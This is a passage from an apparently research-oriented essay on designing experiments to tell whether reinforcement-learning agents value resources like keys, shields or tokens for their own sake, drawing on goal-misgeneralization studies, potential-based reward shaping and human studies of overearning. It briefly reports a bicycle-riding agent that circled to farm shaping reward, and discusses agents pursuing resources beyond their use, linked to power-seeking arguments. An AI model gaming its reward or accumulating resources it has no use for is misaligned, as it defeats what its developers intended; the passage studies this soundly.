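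The liking is measured relative to the exit, so a liking of 0.3 means that a key is worth three tenths of an exit. Multiplying all of the agent's rewards by ten doesn't change this result, but the result still depends on the discount factor. If the agent behaves as though γ were 0.95, a 2-step detour corresponds to a liking of only about 0.088, not 0.154. The experimenter should therefore measure the agent's patience separately, for instance by letting it choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away.

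Real agents also choose with some randomness. One common model, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call *Boltzmann-rational*, makes each action more likely the better it is compared with the others. For two routes, the probability of taking the detour is

1 / (1 + e^(−b(0.729*w* − 0.112)))

where *b* sets how consistently the agent picks the better route. With *b* at 20, an agent with no liking for keys takes the 2-step detour in about 10% of runs, and an agent with a liking of 0.1 takes it in about 31%. So repeated runs can reveal a liking that is too weak to change the best choice, provided that the experimenter knows how often the agent makes a pointless detour anyway. An empty side route of the same length would provide that figure. The agent may also be unsure whether a key really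 is useless, and a price by itself does not separate that uncertainty from a liking.

### Likings that leave no trace

Some likings never lead an agent to give up anything, however the experimenter arranges the corridor. They come from work on *reward shaping*, in which developers add extra rewards along the way to make an agent learn faster. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a case in which this went wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

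Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with a potential of 0 for states that end the run. For a move from *s* to *s′*, the agent then receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In the bicycle case, the agent would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares such rewards to conservative fields in physics, like gravity, where a round trip leaves energy unchanged.

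Suppose that in the corridor without a chest, holding the key has a potential of 0.2 and every other state has a potential of 0. Picking up the key then adds a reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Each later step with the key adds 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, and stepping through the exit adds −0.2. After discounting, the agent gains 0.131 on step 3, loses 0.036 over steps 4 to 6, and loses 0.096 on step 7, for a total of zero apart from rounding. The detour's value is still 0.478, so the agent goes straight to the exit. If the agent simply valued getting the key at 0.2, with no later deductions, the detour's value would rise by 0.146 and the agent would go for the key.

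The cancellation doesn't depend on the layout of the corridor. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the states *s′* that may follow and the maximum is over the next action *a′*. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

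This is the same equation for an agent that receives R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. In any state, the extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. This holds in every environment, because the argument does not depend on which states follow which. No test based on an optimal agent's behaviour can detect a liking of this form, wherever the experimenter places the key.

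These extra rewards can affect an agent's behaviour while it is still learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with a table of stored values that receives these rewards learns exactly as it would without them if its stored values had started higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences and the usual ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. A liking for keys of this form is therefore equivalent to higher starting values. It might lead a half-trained agent to chase keys, but further learning corrects the estimates.

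This holds only if the agent later loses the extra reward it gets for what it likes. The stepping stone that Marklund and colleagues analysed gave the agent a reward of 5 on every step it stayed there. If the 5 had been a potential, the agent would have received it on arrival and lost it on leaving, and staying would have earned nothing extra. The later losses must also match the agent's discount factor. If the agent in the corridor received the same extra rewards but discounted by a factor of 0.8 a step, the later losses would count for less, and the detour would gain about 0.030 from the key. That wouldn't be enough to justify the detour, but it would decide between two routes of equal length.

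Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the rewards, any change that isn't of this form will alter the optimal behaviour in some environment. A liking for keys that is never cancelled by a later loss of reward must therefore change optimal behaviour in some environment, but the experimenter has to find it. A liking that is always cancelled never leads an optimal agent to give anything up for a key, so it isn't a context-free want in the sense used here.

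## Offering a resource that has no possible use

Two experiments with keys and chests come close to an unusable-resource test, in which the agent has to give something up to get a resource it can't use. An experiment with people and chocolate comes even closer.

### Setting up the test

The resource must have been useful in training, or training would have given the agent no reason to want it. The agent must also never have been rewarded just for having it. In a small maze, the experimenter can check both conditions by reading the reward function. For an agent that has handled money or computing power in thousands of tasks, someone has to check those tasks for any that rewarded it just for having them.

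The experimenter then takes away the resource's use. Each way of doing this changes something different in what the agent sees.

| Why the key is useless | What changes in the agent's view | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses it | The chest is missing | That a key is worth nothing without a chest |
| The agent already has enough | It holds more keys | Whether it holds as many keys as there are chests left |
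| The chest is out of reach | A wall closes off the chest | That no path leads to the chest |
| The run ends too soon | A clock, if there is one | Whether enough steps remain to reach the key and then the chest |

Removing the chest is the simplest way to make a key useless, but a room without one may be the least familiar setting for an agent that always had a chest in training. Walling off the chest keeps the room looking almost the same as in training, but an agent that is bad at finding paths will fetch the key because it expects to reach the chest. The experimenter can check for this by giving the agent a key at the start and seeing whether it walks up to chests it can't reach.

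Ending the run early works only if the agent can tell how much time is left. The agents in both Keys and Chests experiments had no memory, and the input to the newer ones contained no step count. Such an agent can't tell the last step of a run from the first, so we learn nothing about what it wants if it grabs a key at the end. The experimenter would have to add a clock and train the agent in rooms where the time left mattered.

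The experimenter should test several situations in which a key is useless, because the agent can go wrong differently in each. An agent that overlooks walls will fetch keys in rooms where a wall blocks the chest, but not in rooms without a chest. An agent that values keys regardless of context will fetch them in both.

In the corridor with a detour, the extra steps needed to get the key are a meaningful penalty only if the agent heavily discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, two extra steps reduce the value of later rewards by 19%. The agents in both Keys and Chests experiments trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so two extra steps reduced it by only 0.2%. Reducing the value of a chest by a tenth for such an agent would take a detour of about 105 steps, and a run in the newer version lasts at most 128.

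The experimenter can make the agent give up more for a useless resource by making it choose between that resource and a reward. Suppose the agent already holds a key and faces two one-way doors, with a chest behind one and only a second key behind the other. If it takes the second key, it gives up a whole chest. If the first door leads to a chest in only one run out of ten, the agent gives up a tenth of a chest on average, provided that it learned in training how often a door of that colour leads to a chest.

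The experimenter also freezes the network's weights so that feedback during the test can't change them. An agent with a memory can still adjust within a run, so the experimenter should clear its memory before each run and count only its first choice.

The rate at which the agent takes useless keys means little without something to compare it with. A good test offers three other things at the same price:

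- a usable copy of the key, in the same place, with a chest that the agent can reach
- a familiar object that never had a use, such as a vase that stood in every training room
- an object that the agent has never seen

Suppose an agent takes a detour to get the usable key in 90 runs out of 100, the useless key in 60, the vase in 10 and the new object in 15. It detours for keys when it should, and it detours for useless keys far more often than for the vase or the new object. If it detoured for the useless key in only 12 runs, that would be no more than its usual rate of pointless detours. If it detoured for the new object in 60 runs, it might be drawn to anything unusual, including a key in an odd setting. If it detoured for the usable key in only 15 runs, the experimenter couldn't conclude anything, because either the agent is bad at the task or the detour is too long.

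### Too many keys

The first experiment close to this design was one of Langosco and colleagues' 2022 demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They modified a video game, following Matthew Barnett's 2019 suggestion. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys. When it reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens, and the agent earns a reward and loses one key.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. Langosco and colleagues then put the trained agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The extra trips delayed its remaining rewards, and its average return was much lower than in training.

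The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent holds. Occasionally the agent headed for these and spent the rest of the run trying to collect them, giving up at least one chest it could have opened. The pictures were useless to it, since it already had the keys and could never reach the display. The most likely explanation is that the network responds in much the same way to a key in the display and a key in the maze. If so, the agent was mistaken about where the keys were, and we can't tell what it would have done without the mistake.

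Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They note that other goals could explain its behaviour in their experiments, and that they only needed to find one plausible goal that differed from the intended one. To show that the agent values keys, an experimenter would also have to rule out those other goals.

### Three keys and ten chests, or ten and three

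In 2025 Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with fixed numbers of keys and chests. A mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid, about a quarter of which is walls. The usual training maze has 3 keys and 10 chests, and the unusual one has 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either maze, and the run ends when it has opened three or after 128 steps.

The agent receives the maze as five layers of yes-or-no squares, which mark the walls, the mouse, the closed chests, the keys in the maze and the keys the agent is holding. The separate layer for held keys makes it much harder for the network to confuse them with keys in the maze, as the 2022 agent seems to have done.

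Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of unusual mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents with none and some with only unusual mazes. They then measured each agent's return in 256 unusual mazes. With ordinary training, agents did badly until the share reached about 1 in 10, as with cheese in the corner. The same agents did well in the usual mazes, so they had learned the game.

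Agents trained only on mazes with 10 keys had the reverse problem and did poorly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. Both kinds of agent seem to have learned what worked in the mazes they trained on, not a general rule about when a key is worth fetching.

A low return could also come from an agent that is lost or confused. In the mazes with cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this by scoring the agents under the stand-in goal, such as reaching the corner, and found that agents that missed the cheese still scored well. They considered the stand-in goal hard to define for Keys and Chests, where it could, for example, give 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1, so they instead report the average number of keys the agent held during a run. An agent can't use more than three keys in the unusual mazes, so they take a higher number as a sign that it puts too much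 weight on collecting keys. The average rose in the same training conditions in which the return fell.

This is good evidence that the agents did badly because they were busy collecting keys, but it doesn't measure how much they value a key. Some surplus keys lie on the shortest path to a chest, so the agents pick them up without a detour. Collecting keys early also raises the average, even if the agents collect no more keys in total.

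### Training on the mazes where the agent loses most

The regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested differ in how they find the mazes where the agent loses most. One method draws new mazes from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 mazes, and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes a dozen small random changes to stored mazes, such as moving a wall or a key, and keeps the changed versions if the regret is high.

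Both methods require the best possible return in a maze. Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the best route opens the chests on steps 10, 20 and 30. With a discount factor of 0.999, that route returns about 2.94. An agent that gathers all 10 keys first might open the chests on steps 70, 80 and 90, for a return of about 2.77. Its regret is the difference, 0.17, and a method that can calculate it will keep replaying the maze.

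Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate the best return exactly because the mazes are small. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys and the order to take them, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to alternate keys and chests so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. A computer program can try all 21,600 combinations. Using these exact returns, ACCEL produced agents that did well even when only 1 in 100,000 mazes in the underlying mixture was of the unusual kind.

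A developer usually can't calculate the best return, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate of regret, which is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze minus its current average. If the agent in the example has gathered all ten keys on every visit, its highest and average returns are both 2.77, so the estimated regret is 0 and the method drops the maze from the store. The agent is unlikely to do better by accident, because chests are scarce in these mazes. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, seemingly because it made more versions of the wrong mazes.

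The variant that can edit ordinary mazes into unusual ones avoided the problem. Each time it edited a maze, it made either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. This filled the store with unusual mazes under both ways of measuring regret. But the developers had to know in advance that the ratio of keys to chests mattered.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the mazes where the agent earned least, and the resulting agents did badly even in the usual mazes. They suspect that the method mostly found mazes in which the agent earned nothing and so had nothing to learn from. In the version with cheese in the corner, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, for most of the training mixtures.

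Even perfect regret-based training removes only the key collecting that substantially reduces reward. If an agent has enough keys and one chest left to open, a ten-step detour for another key loses at most about 0.01 of the reward for a chest. The agent could therefore keep a small preference for keys with almost no regret. An experimenter looking for this preference has to test situations where collecting a key loses more reward.

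### Do these agents want keys?

The simplest description of both experiments is that the agents came to want keys. For three reasons the data don't establish it.

In the usual mazes of the 2025 version, the agent held at most three keys, and at least eight chests stayed closed until the run ended. Except in the occasional maze where walls cut off some chests, it never had as many keys as there were chests left, so training gave the network no reason to learn to check whether it had enough. An agent that values only chests, and has learned that every key can open one, will also collect all ten keys. Its cached value for a key is close to that of a chest, because each key it picked up in training could open one.

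The experimenters also didn't vary the length of the trip. At a discount factor of 0.999, the ten-step trip before the last chest is worthwhile for an agent that values a key at a hundredth of a chest, as well as for one that values a key as highly as a chest.

The agent may also lose whole chests by running out of time, which would be a much larger loss. But the 2025 agent can't anticipate this because its input doesn't include a clock. If it fetches its ninth key on step 100 and then fails to reach a chest by step 128, it hasn't chosen the key over the chest, because it would have made the same trip with a thousand steps left.

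Finally, some of the keys were useful. An agent in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests needs three keys, and it can make sense to gather two or three before opening a chest if they lie close together. Only the keys it collects after the third are surplus, so which keys are surplus depends on the agent's route. The run also ends as soon as every chest is open, so these experiments never show how an agent behaves in a maze with keys but no closed chests.

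A small change to the 2025 version would fix the last problem and partly fix the first. The experimenter could start the agent with three keys in hand, in a maze with seven more keys and three chests. The seven keys are then useless from the first step, and the agent has held three keys before, so that part of the scene is familiar. For comparison, the experimenter could use the same maze with ten chests, where the seven keys are useful. An agent that goes for the keys equally often in both mazes either ignores the number of chests or wants keys regardless. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter could train the agent on some mazes that require counting objects other than keys, which would show whether it can count, and then run the test again. If the agent can count and still fetches the surplus keys, a failure to learn counting becomes a weaker explanation.

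Training on more unusual mazes until the behaviour disappears doesn't show whether it came from a want for keys or from an outdated estimate of what they are worth. The training would correct the estimate, but it would also weaken the want, since an agent that acts on it earns less in those mazes.

### Chocolate that people can't take home

People also collect things they can't use. *Overearning* (2013), by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues, studied whether people work for more than they need. This is hard to establish in ordinary life, because someone who seems to earn too much may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. The researchers designed an experiment that removed those reasons.

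Each participant sat at a computer, listened to pleasant piano music, and could press a button to interrupt it with a brief noise like wood being sawn. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), a magazine article from Hsee's own business school, some people earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and others earned one for every 120. In a second phase they could eat the chocolates they had earned. They knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers with them.

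On average, the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5. Those earnings correspond to roughly 215 noises for the high earners and 300 for the low earners. *Overearning* concludes that people work about the same amount whatever the earning rate, so they are more likely to earn too much when the rate is high.

The high earners may have misjudged how much chocolate they would want. A separate group, who only heard the procedure described, thought about four chocolates would be enough, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. HuffPost gives a similar forecast of 3.75 but attributes it to the participants themselves. The Association, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, is probably right about who made the forecast, because in the next experiment people who made a forecast first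 behaved differently.

In that experiment, people earned jokes instead of chocolates and had to go through all of them in three minutes. The more jokes they earned, the faster each one disappeared. The best number was 6.6 on average. People who started straight away earned 11.3 jokes. Hsee and his colleagues asked the others beforehand how many jokes they wanted, and they earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

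A further experiment checked whether people had simply enjoyed pressing the button. They earned a chocolate for every 10 noises, and when they reached 12 chocolates, some of them received a message that they couldn't earn any more. They could still listen to the noise. The Association for Psychological Science reports that these people listened to fewer noises than those without a limit, and felt happier.

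In these experiments, unlike the ones with keys and chests, participants had to listen to noise to earn each chocolate, they had no use for the leftovers, and they had heard the rules and could count. Even so, Hsee and his colleagues don't conclude that people want chocolate for its own sake. They call the behaviour *mindless accumulation*, a tendency to work until you feel tired rather than until you have enough. The experiment with jokes supports them. If people had wanted a pile of jokes regardless of whether they could enjoy them, asking how many they wanted should have made little difference.

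The agents in the mazes may follow a similar rule of collecting keys until none are left. That rule worked perfectly in training, where the agent could use every key. An agent following it would collect surplus keys without valuing them. If collecting them required a large enough sacrifice, the agent might abandon the rule to pursue chests, much as the participants dropped their habit when asked a question.

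Some evidence suggests that wanting plays a part for some people. In *When enough is not enough*, a laboratory study of 153 people found that greedier people overearned more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that this was because they considered the pursuit of wealth more important, but they didn't find the work any less unpleasant. This is stronger evidence than the surplus alone, because it connects people's behavior in one task with a trait that also shows up outside it. An experimenter could look for the same connection in agents by training a few dozen with different random starting weights, counting the surplus keys each one collects in the maze, and then having them choose between the two one-way doors. If the agents that collect the most surplus keys also give up the most for a useless key behind a door, a stopping rule that applies only in mazes can't explain the connection.

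## Removing the tasks that made an option valuable

The mazes with surplus keys put an agent in a situation it rarely or never encountered in training. A task-removal test can change much less, because it removes only the tasks that made the option valuable. The option and what the agent gives up to get it stay the same.

Suppose an agent earns a point for each parcel it sorts, and more points for fetching spare parts from a storeroom when customers order them. The storeroom locks permanently unless the agent walks over and presses a button every 15 steps, and the agent sorts one fewer parcel for each walk. As long as orders come in, an agent that cares only about points keeps pressing the button. The experimenter then stops the orders.

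The tasks have to stop for good, because an option is still worth something if they might resume. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will order a part worth 20 parcels, keeping the door open is worth two parcels on average, and giving up one parcel to do so is good judgement. This is gwern's point about insurance. The test needs an option that can never be exercised, meaning one that can't earn the agent anything for the rest of its time in the environment, whatever it does. An open door is such an option when every room behind it is empty or sealed.

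### Three ways to take the use away

The experimenter can set the later reward to zero, so that the agent can still fetch parts and hand them over but earns nothing for them. Another method is to break the path from the option to the reward, for example by blocking the corridor between the storeroom and the customers, so that the parts keep their value but the agent can't deliver them. The experimenter can also leave the agent at its desk and tell it that the orders have ended.

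If the agent isn't told about the change, it should discover it without using the option. An agent that pressed the button, went into the storeroom and came back with nothing would learn something about the button itself, much as a rat that falls ill at a lever may come to avoid the lever. To prevent this, the experimenter can start the agent inside the storeroom for a few runs with learning switched on, then freeze its weights, return it to its desk and offer it the button. An agent with no memory whose weights were already frozen would learn nothing from these runs, so it has to be able to see the change from where it chooses.

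An announcement helps only if the agent can interpret it, but training the agent on this particular announcement would spoil the test, because the agent would have practised giving up the storeroom. A developer could instead put a lamp over each of a dozen places, including the storeroom, and turn a lamp red whenever that place has no more work, but keep the storeroom's lamp from turning red until the test. If the agent avoids other places with red lamps but still pays for the storeroom, it has probably understood the signal. If it ignores every red lamp, we can't conclude anything about the storeroom.

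### What each kind of learner works out

These methods aren't interchangeable, because some learners adapt to one change and not to another. For example, suppose an agent in a very small room stands beside a key. It can take the key in one step, and in the next step go through a door to a chest that gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the key is worth 0.9 both to a learner with cached values and to a planner.

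Another kind of learner uses the successor representation, the stored forecast of later states that can also make an agent stop pressing for spoiled food without planning. *Predictive representations* defines it as a table M, in which M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to state s′ that the agent expects after leaving state s. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

where r(s′) is the reward the agent expects in s′ and the sum runs over all states. For an agent beside the key, the forecast is 1 for holding the key, which comes next, and 0.9 for reaching the chest, one step later. Holding the key pays 0 and the chest pays 1, so the value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

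The experimenter now starts the agent several times at the door with the key already in its hand, so that it learns what has changed past that point without taking the key again.

| What has changed | Cached value of taking the key | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The chest is empty | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| The door is sealed | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |

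When the chest is empty, the successor representation needs only one new number, the reward for the chest. *Reward Bases* calls the recalculation trivial and the revaluation instantaneous. When the door is sealed, the learner discovers that standing at the door no longer leads to the chest. But its forecast for the place beside the key is a separate entry, which still has 0.9 for the chest. Since the chest's reward hasn't changed, the key looks as good as before. The learner corrects that entry only by taking the key again, as gradually as it would correct a cached value.

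A successor representation can also make an agent stop valuing an option that is still useful. Suppose the door opens onto two rooms with rewards of 1 and 0.6, and the agent has always gone to the better one. Beside the key, its forecast is 0.9 for the better room and 0 for the other. If the experimenter empties the better room, this agent values the key at 0, whereas a planner switches rooms and values it at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. So an agent that stops valuing an option hasn't necessarily worked out that the option is useless. To check, the experimenter can leave the reward in the second room in some runs.

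If an agent stops paying for the key when the chest is empty but keeps paying when the door is sealed, an outdated forecast explains this better than a desire for keys. If it keeps paying in both cases, the cause could be a cached value, a value-free habit or a desire for keys. Sealing the door is therefore the weaker method if the experimenter can use only one, because it also leaves an outdated forecast as a possible explanation.

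### People and changed paths

People show the same difference. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, had people watch sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, until they knew which sequence had the larger reward. The researchers then showed only the last two pictures of each sequence. In some games they had swapped the rewards, and in others they had swapped the final pictures, with each reward staying with its picture. Both changes made the other sequence the better one. Without showing the opening pictures again, the researchers asked people which of them they now preferred.

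The 58 people in the analysis changed their preference more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of pictures, and they took longer to answer after the swap of pictures. After either swap, they changed their preference more than in games where nothing had changed, so they weren't just forgetful or careless.

Perhaps people learn about rewards more easily than about paths. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which uses similar tasks, simulates a planner that does, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. Momennejad and colleagues' second experiment provides a check. People chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward appeared in a room they had learned to pass over. The paths had not changed, but a stored forecast would still lead to the old room. People adjusted about as poorly as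 they did when the paths had changed. Based on the study's regression coefficients, the odds that people switched their opening choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change of reward as after a change of path.

Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine stored forecasts with some planning, since a pure successor representation wouldn't have adapted to a new path at all. This complicates task-removal tests, because the same person could look attached to an option or sensibly indifferent to it, depending on how the experimenter made it useless.

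### When learning resumes

If the agent's values may be outdated, we can let it learn again and see whether the behaviour fades. In the small room, the agent has already learned that standing at the door with the key is worth nothing. If it moves its estimates halfway towards each new result, its value for taking the key falls from 0.9 to 0.45 after one trip, 0.23 after two and 0.11 after three. An agent that wants keys for their own sake would presumably keep taking them.

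How far the agent's estimate of the key's value falls depends on how many points it gives up to take the key. Suppose it can have 0.3 points immediately instead of the key. After it takes the key twice, its estimate is 0.23, so it chooses the points from then on. Because it no longer takes the key, the estimate stays at 0.23. If the offer drops to 0.2 points, it will take the key again. So an agent that no longer gives up many points for the key may still give up a few, only because it stopped taking the key before its estimate had finished falling.

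A pigeon's behaviour shows how much this can look like desire. In the chapter *Operant Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes an experimenter who trains a pigeon to peck a spot on a wall for food and then removes the spot. The bird keeps returning to the place, cocks its eye and may even peck weakly, until the behaviour dies out. An onlooker would say that the pigeon is looking for the spot. Skinner explains the behaviour by the pigeon's history: seeing the spot usually came before food, so seeing it became rewarding and the pigeon learned to look. A learner with cached values would behave the same way.

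We can learn even less from fading in a neural network, because further training weakens a want as well as correcting an estimate, as with the agents in the mazes. On the first trip after the change, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. This negative error makes the actor less likely to take the key again, whether it took the key because of the critic's estimate, out of reflex, or because something in the network amounts to wanting keys.

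Persistence is a bit more informative, but only when the agent gives up enough reward for training to discourage the behavior. An agent that still gives up half a chest for a useless key after thousands of trips is probably getting some reward for keys that the experimenter has overlooked.

### Shields without monsters

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built an environment in which the agent can remove the need for shields by using them to destroy all the monsters. Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and picking up a shield earns none. The agent loses 1 point if it runs into a monster without a shield. If it holds a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent and occasionally move twice in a turn, so they can catch it. The best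 plan is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

Shah and colleagues trained some agents on runs of 25 steps and others on runs of 100 or 200 steps. They used ten random seeds for each length and trained every agent for at least 3 billion steps. They excluded the best and worst of each ten and tested the rest in runs of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step runs had rarely seen a grid without them. In the tests, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, and they collected fewer apples as a result. The agents trained on 100-step runs and those trained on 200-step runs behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, both groups collected shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random and picks them up only by chance.

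This experiment comes close to a task-removal test. The shields had a real use and lost it, the agent could see from the full grid that no monster remained, and collecting shields took time it could have spent on apples. The random agent shows how often an agent picks up shields by accident. The result also bears on Turner's argument about power. All the agents had the same rewards and the same grid, but those whose training continued past the last monster learned to act as if they wanted shields only when shields were useful.

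The experiment doesn't show why the other agents kept collecting shields. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals consistent with the 25-step runs, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them, and they place these agents somewhere in the middle because the agents did eat some apples. Their definition of a goal requires only that the behaviour fits it, not that the network represents or desires it. A cached value explains the behaviour equally well, as it did for the surplus keys, because the critic had seen almost no grids without monsters, so its training did not push it to tie the value of a shield to the number of monsters. The length of the test doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that isn't learning will repeat the same mistake for as long as it runs.

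The agents trained on short runs also faced two changes at once. The monsters disappeared, and the run continued past the point where it had always ended. An experimenter could separate the effects of these changes by starting an agent in a grid with no monsters and stopping after 25 steps. Counting the shields an agent holds would be another check. An agent can carry up to ten, but five are enough for five monsters. If it goes for a sixth while monsters remain, the absence of monsters can't fully explain why it collects shields it doesn't need.

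It would also help to express the collecting as a number. In another of their environments, where agents chop trees, Shah and colleagues measure how strongly an agent goes for trees by its *affinity*,

(agent's score − random agent's score) / (greedy agent's score − random agent's score)

where the greedy agent always goes for a tree. The same formula would work for shields. If a random agent picked up 4 shields in 100 steps without monsters, a greedy one 24 and the agent under test 14, its affinity would be 0.5.

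The tree environment also shows how slowly behaviour can fade while an agent is still learning. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, and hardly at all when none are left. The agent, which never stopped learning, cleared most of its grids completely as it got better at chopping, then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to leave a few trees standing. A slow fade may have little to do with how strongly an agent wants something, since an empty grid gives it few chances to learn anything about trees.

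Behaviour can also outlast its purpose without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities. In each, the computer asks for the missing values and then answers. Given a sum with nothing missing, such as 6 + 2, Gopher often asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though its instructions said to give the value once it knew all the quantities. It was probably copying the pattern in its examples, which all had a question before the answer, rather than seeking information about 6.

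### Money that nobody spends

A shield or a key has one use, while money, computing power and access rights have many. Skinner thought this difference matters. If the same behaviour leads to food on one occasion and to something else on another, its immediate result becomes what he called a *generalized reinforcer*, which rewards a person whatever they lack at the moment. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior*, he applied the idea to successful control of the physical world, which he thought may explain why people enjoy crafts, art and games such as billiards. His main example was money, which he claimed reinforces people even when they don't exchange it for anything, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*.

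This argument is older than Turner's and similar to it, but it concerns money or mastery instead of power. It also makes task removal harder. Suppose a key opens a chest worth 1 in half of the runs and a cupboard worth 0.6 in the other half, for an average of 0.8. An agent that doesn't know in advance which it will find values taking the key at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the experimenter empties only the chest, the key is still worth 0.27, so an agent is right to give up 0.2 for it. If a resource served fifty tasks, the experimenter has to remove all fifty to make it worthless.

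Skinner's remark doesn't show that money stays rewarding after losing its backing, because the people he had in mind could still have spent it. Elsewhere, Skinner treats the backing as essential. In his example, a rifleman learns to feel whether a shot was good before the bullet lands, and that feeling keeps rewarding good shooting only as long as reports from the target confirm it. Money has had many kinds of backing, so it might stay rewarding longer than the rifleman's feeling after losing them all, but that would have to be tested.

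Tokens are the natural way to run this kind of test. An animal earns tokens by pressing a lever and later exchanges them for food. The experimenter then closes the exchange permanently and lets the animal find that out, perhaps by giving it free tokens that the exchange won't accept. The lever keeps delivering tokens to half of the animals and delivers nothing to the other half. Animals in either group could keep pressing out of habit, but if those still receiving tokens press more, the tokens are sustaining some of the pressing. To test Skinner's idea about many uses, the experimenter would compare tokens that used to buy only food with tokens that used to buy food, water and access to a running wheel.

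The most convincing result would be an animal that learns a new action, such as pulling a chain, to get tokens that it can no longer exchange. Because the animal has no habit of pulling the chain and no cached value for doing so, the tokens must be what motivates it. It might still be acting on an outdated value of the tokens, though, so the experimenter would have to check whether the pulling lasts. An experimenter could run the same test on a trained agent, provided that training can add the new action using only the reward that the agent's own value estimate supplies.

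### Paying to keep doors open

People will give up money to keep options that are worth little to them. In *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), people played a computer game with three doors. Clicking on a door moved a player into a room, where each click paid a few cents. Players had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, so every move to another room used up a click that could have earned money. All the doors stayed available for some players, but for the others a door lost a fifteenth of its width with each click they made elsewhere and disappeared after 15 such clicks. Clicking on a door before it disappeared restored it to full size.

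In the first version, every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, but payments varied more in some rooms than in others. The best plan was to pick a room and stay there. Even so, players whose doors could vanish moved between rooms more than twice as often as the others.

| Version of the game | Moves when doors stay | Moves when doors can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average pay in all rooms | 7.5 | 16.7 |
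| Equal pay, 100 practice clicks first, half of the players pay a fee to move | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Unequal pay | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Unequal pay, and a vanished door comes back free | 6.1 | 10.4 |

To keep all three doors by rotating through the rooms, a player has to move at least every seventh click, or about 14 times in 100 clicks. The average of 16.7 is close to that. Compared with staying in one room, these players lost 14% of their possible earnings, and those with permanent doors lost 8%.

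Players might move between rooms to find out which one pays best. To test this, Shin and Ariely told some players that all the rooms paid the same on average and showed them how the payments varied. This didn't change the effect of vanishing doors. They also counted how often a player went to a room, clicked once and left, which uses three clicks and reveals almost nothing. Players did this 0.36 times on average when doors could vanish and 0.07 times when they couldn't.

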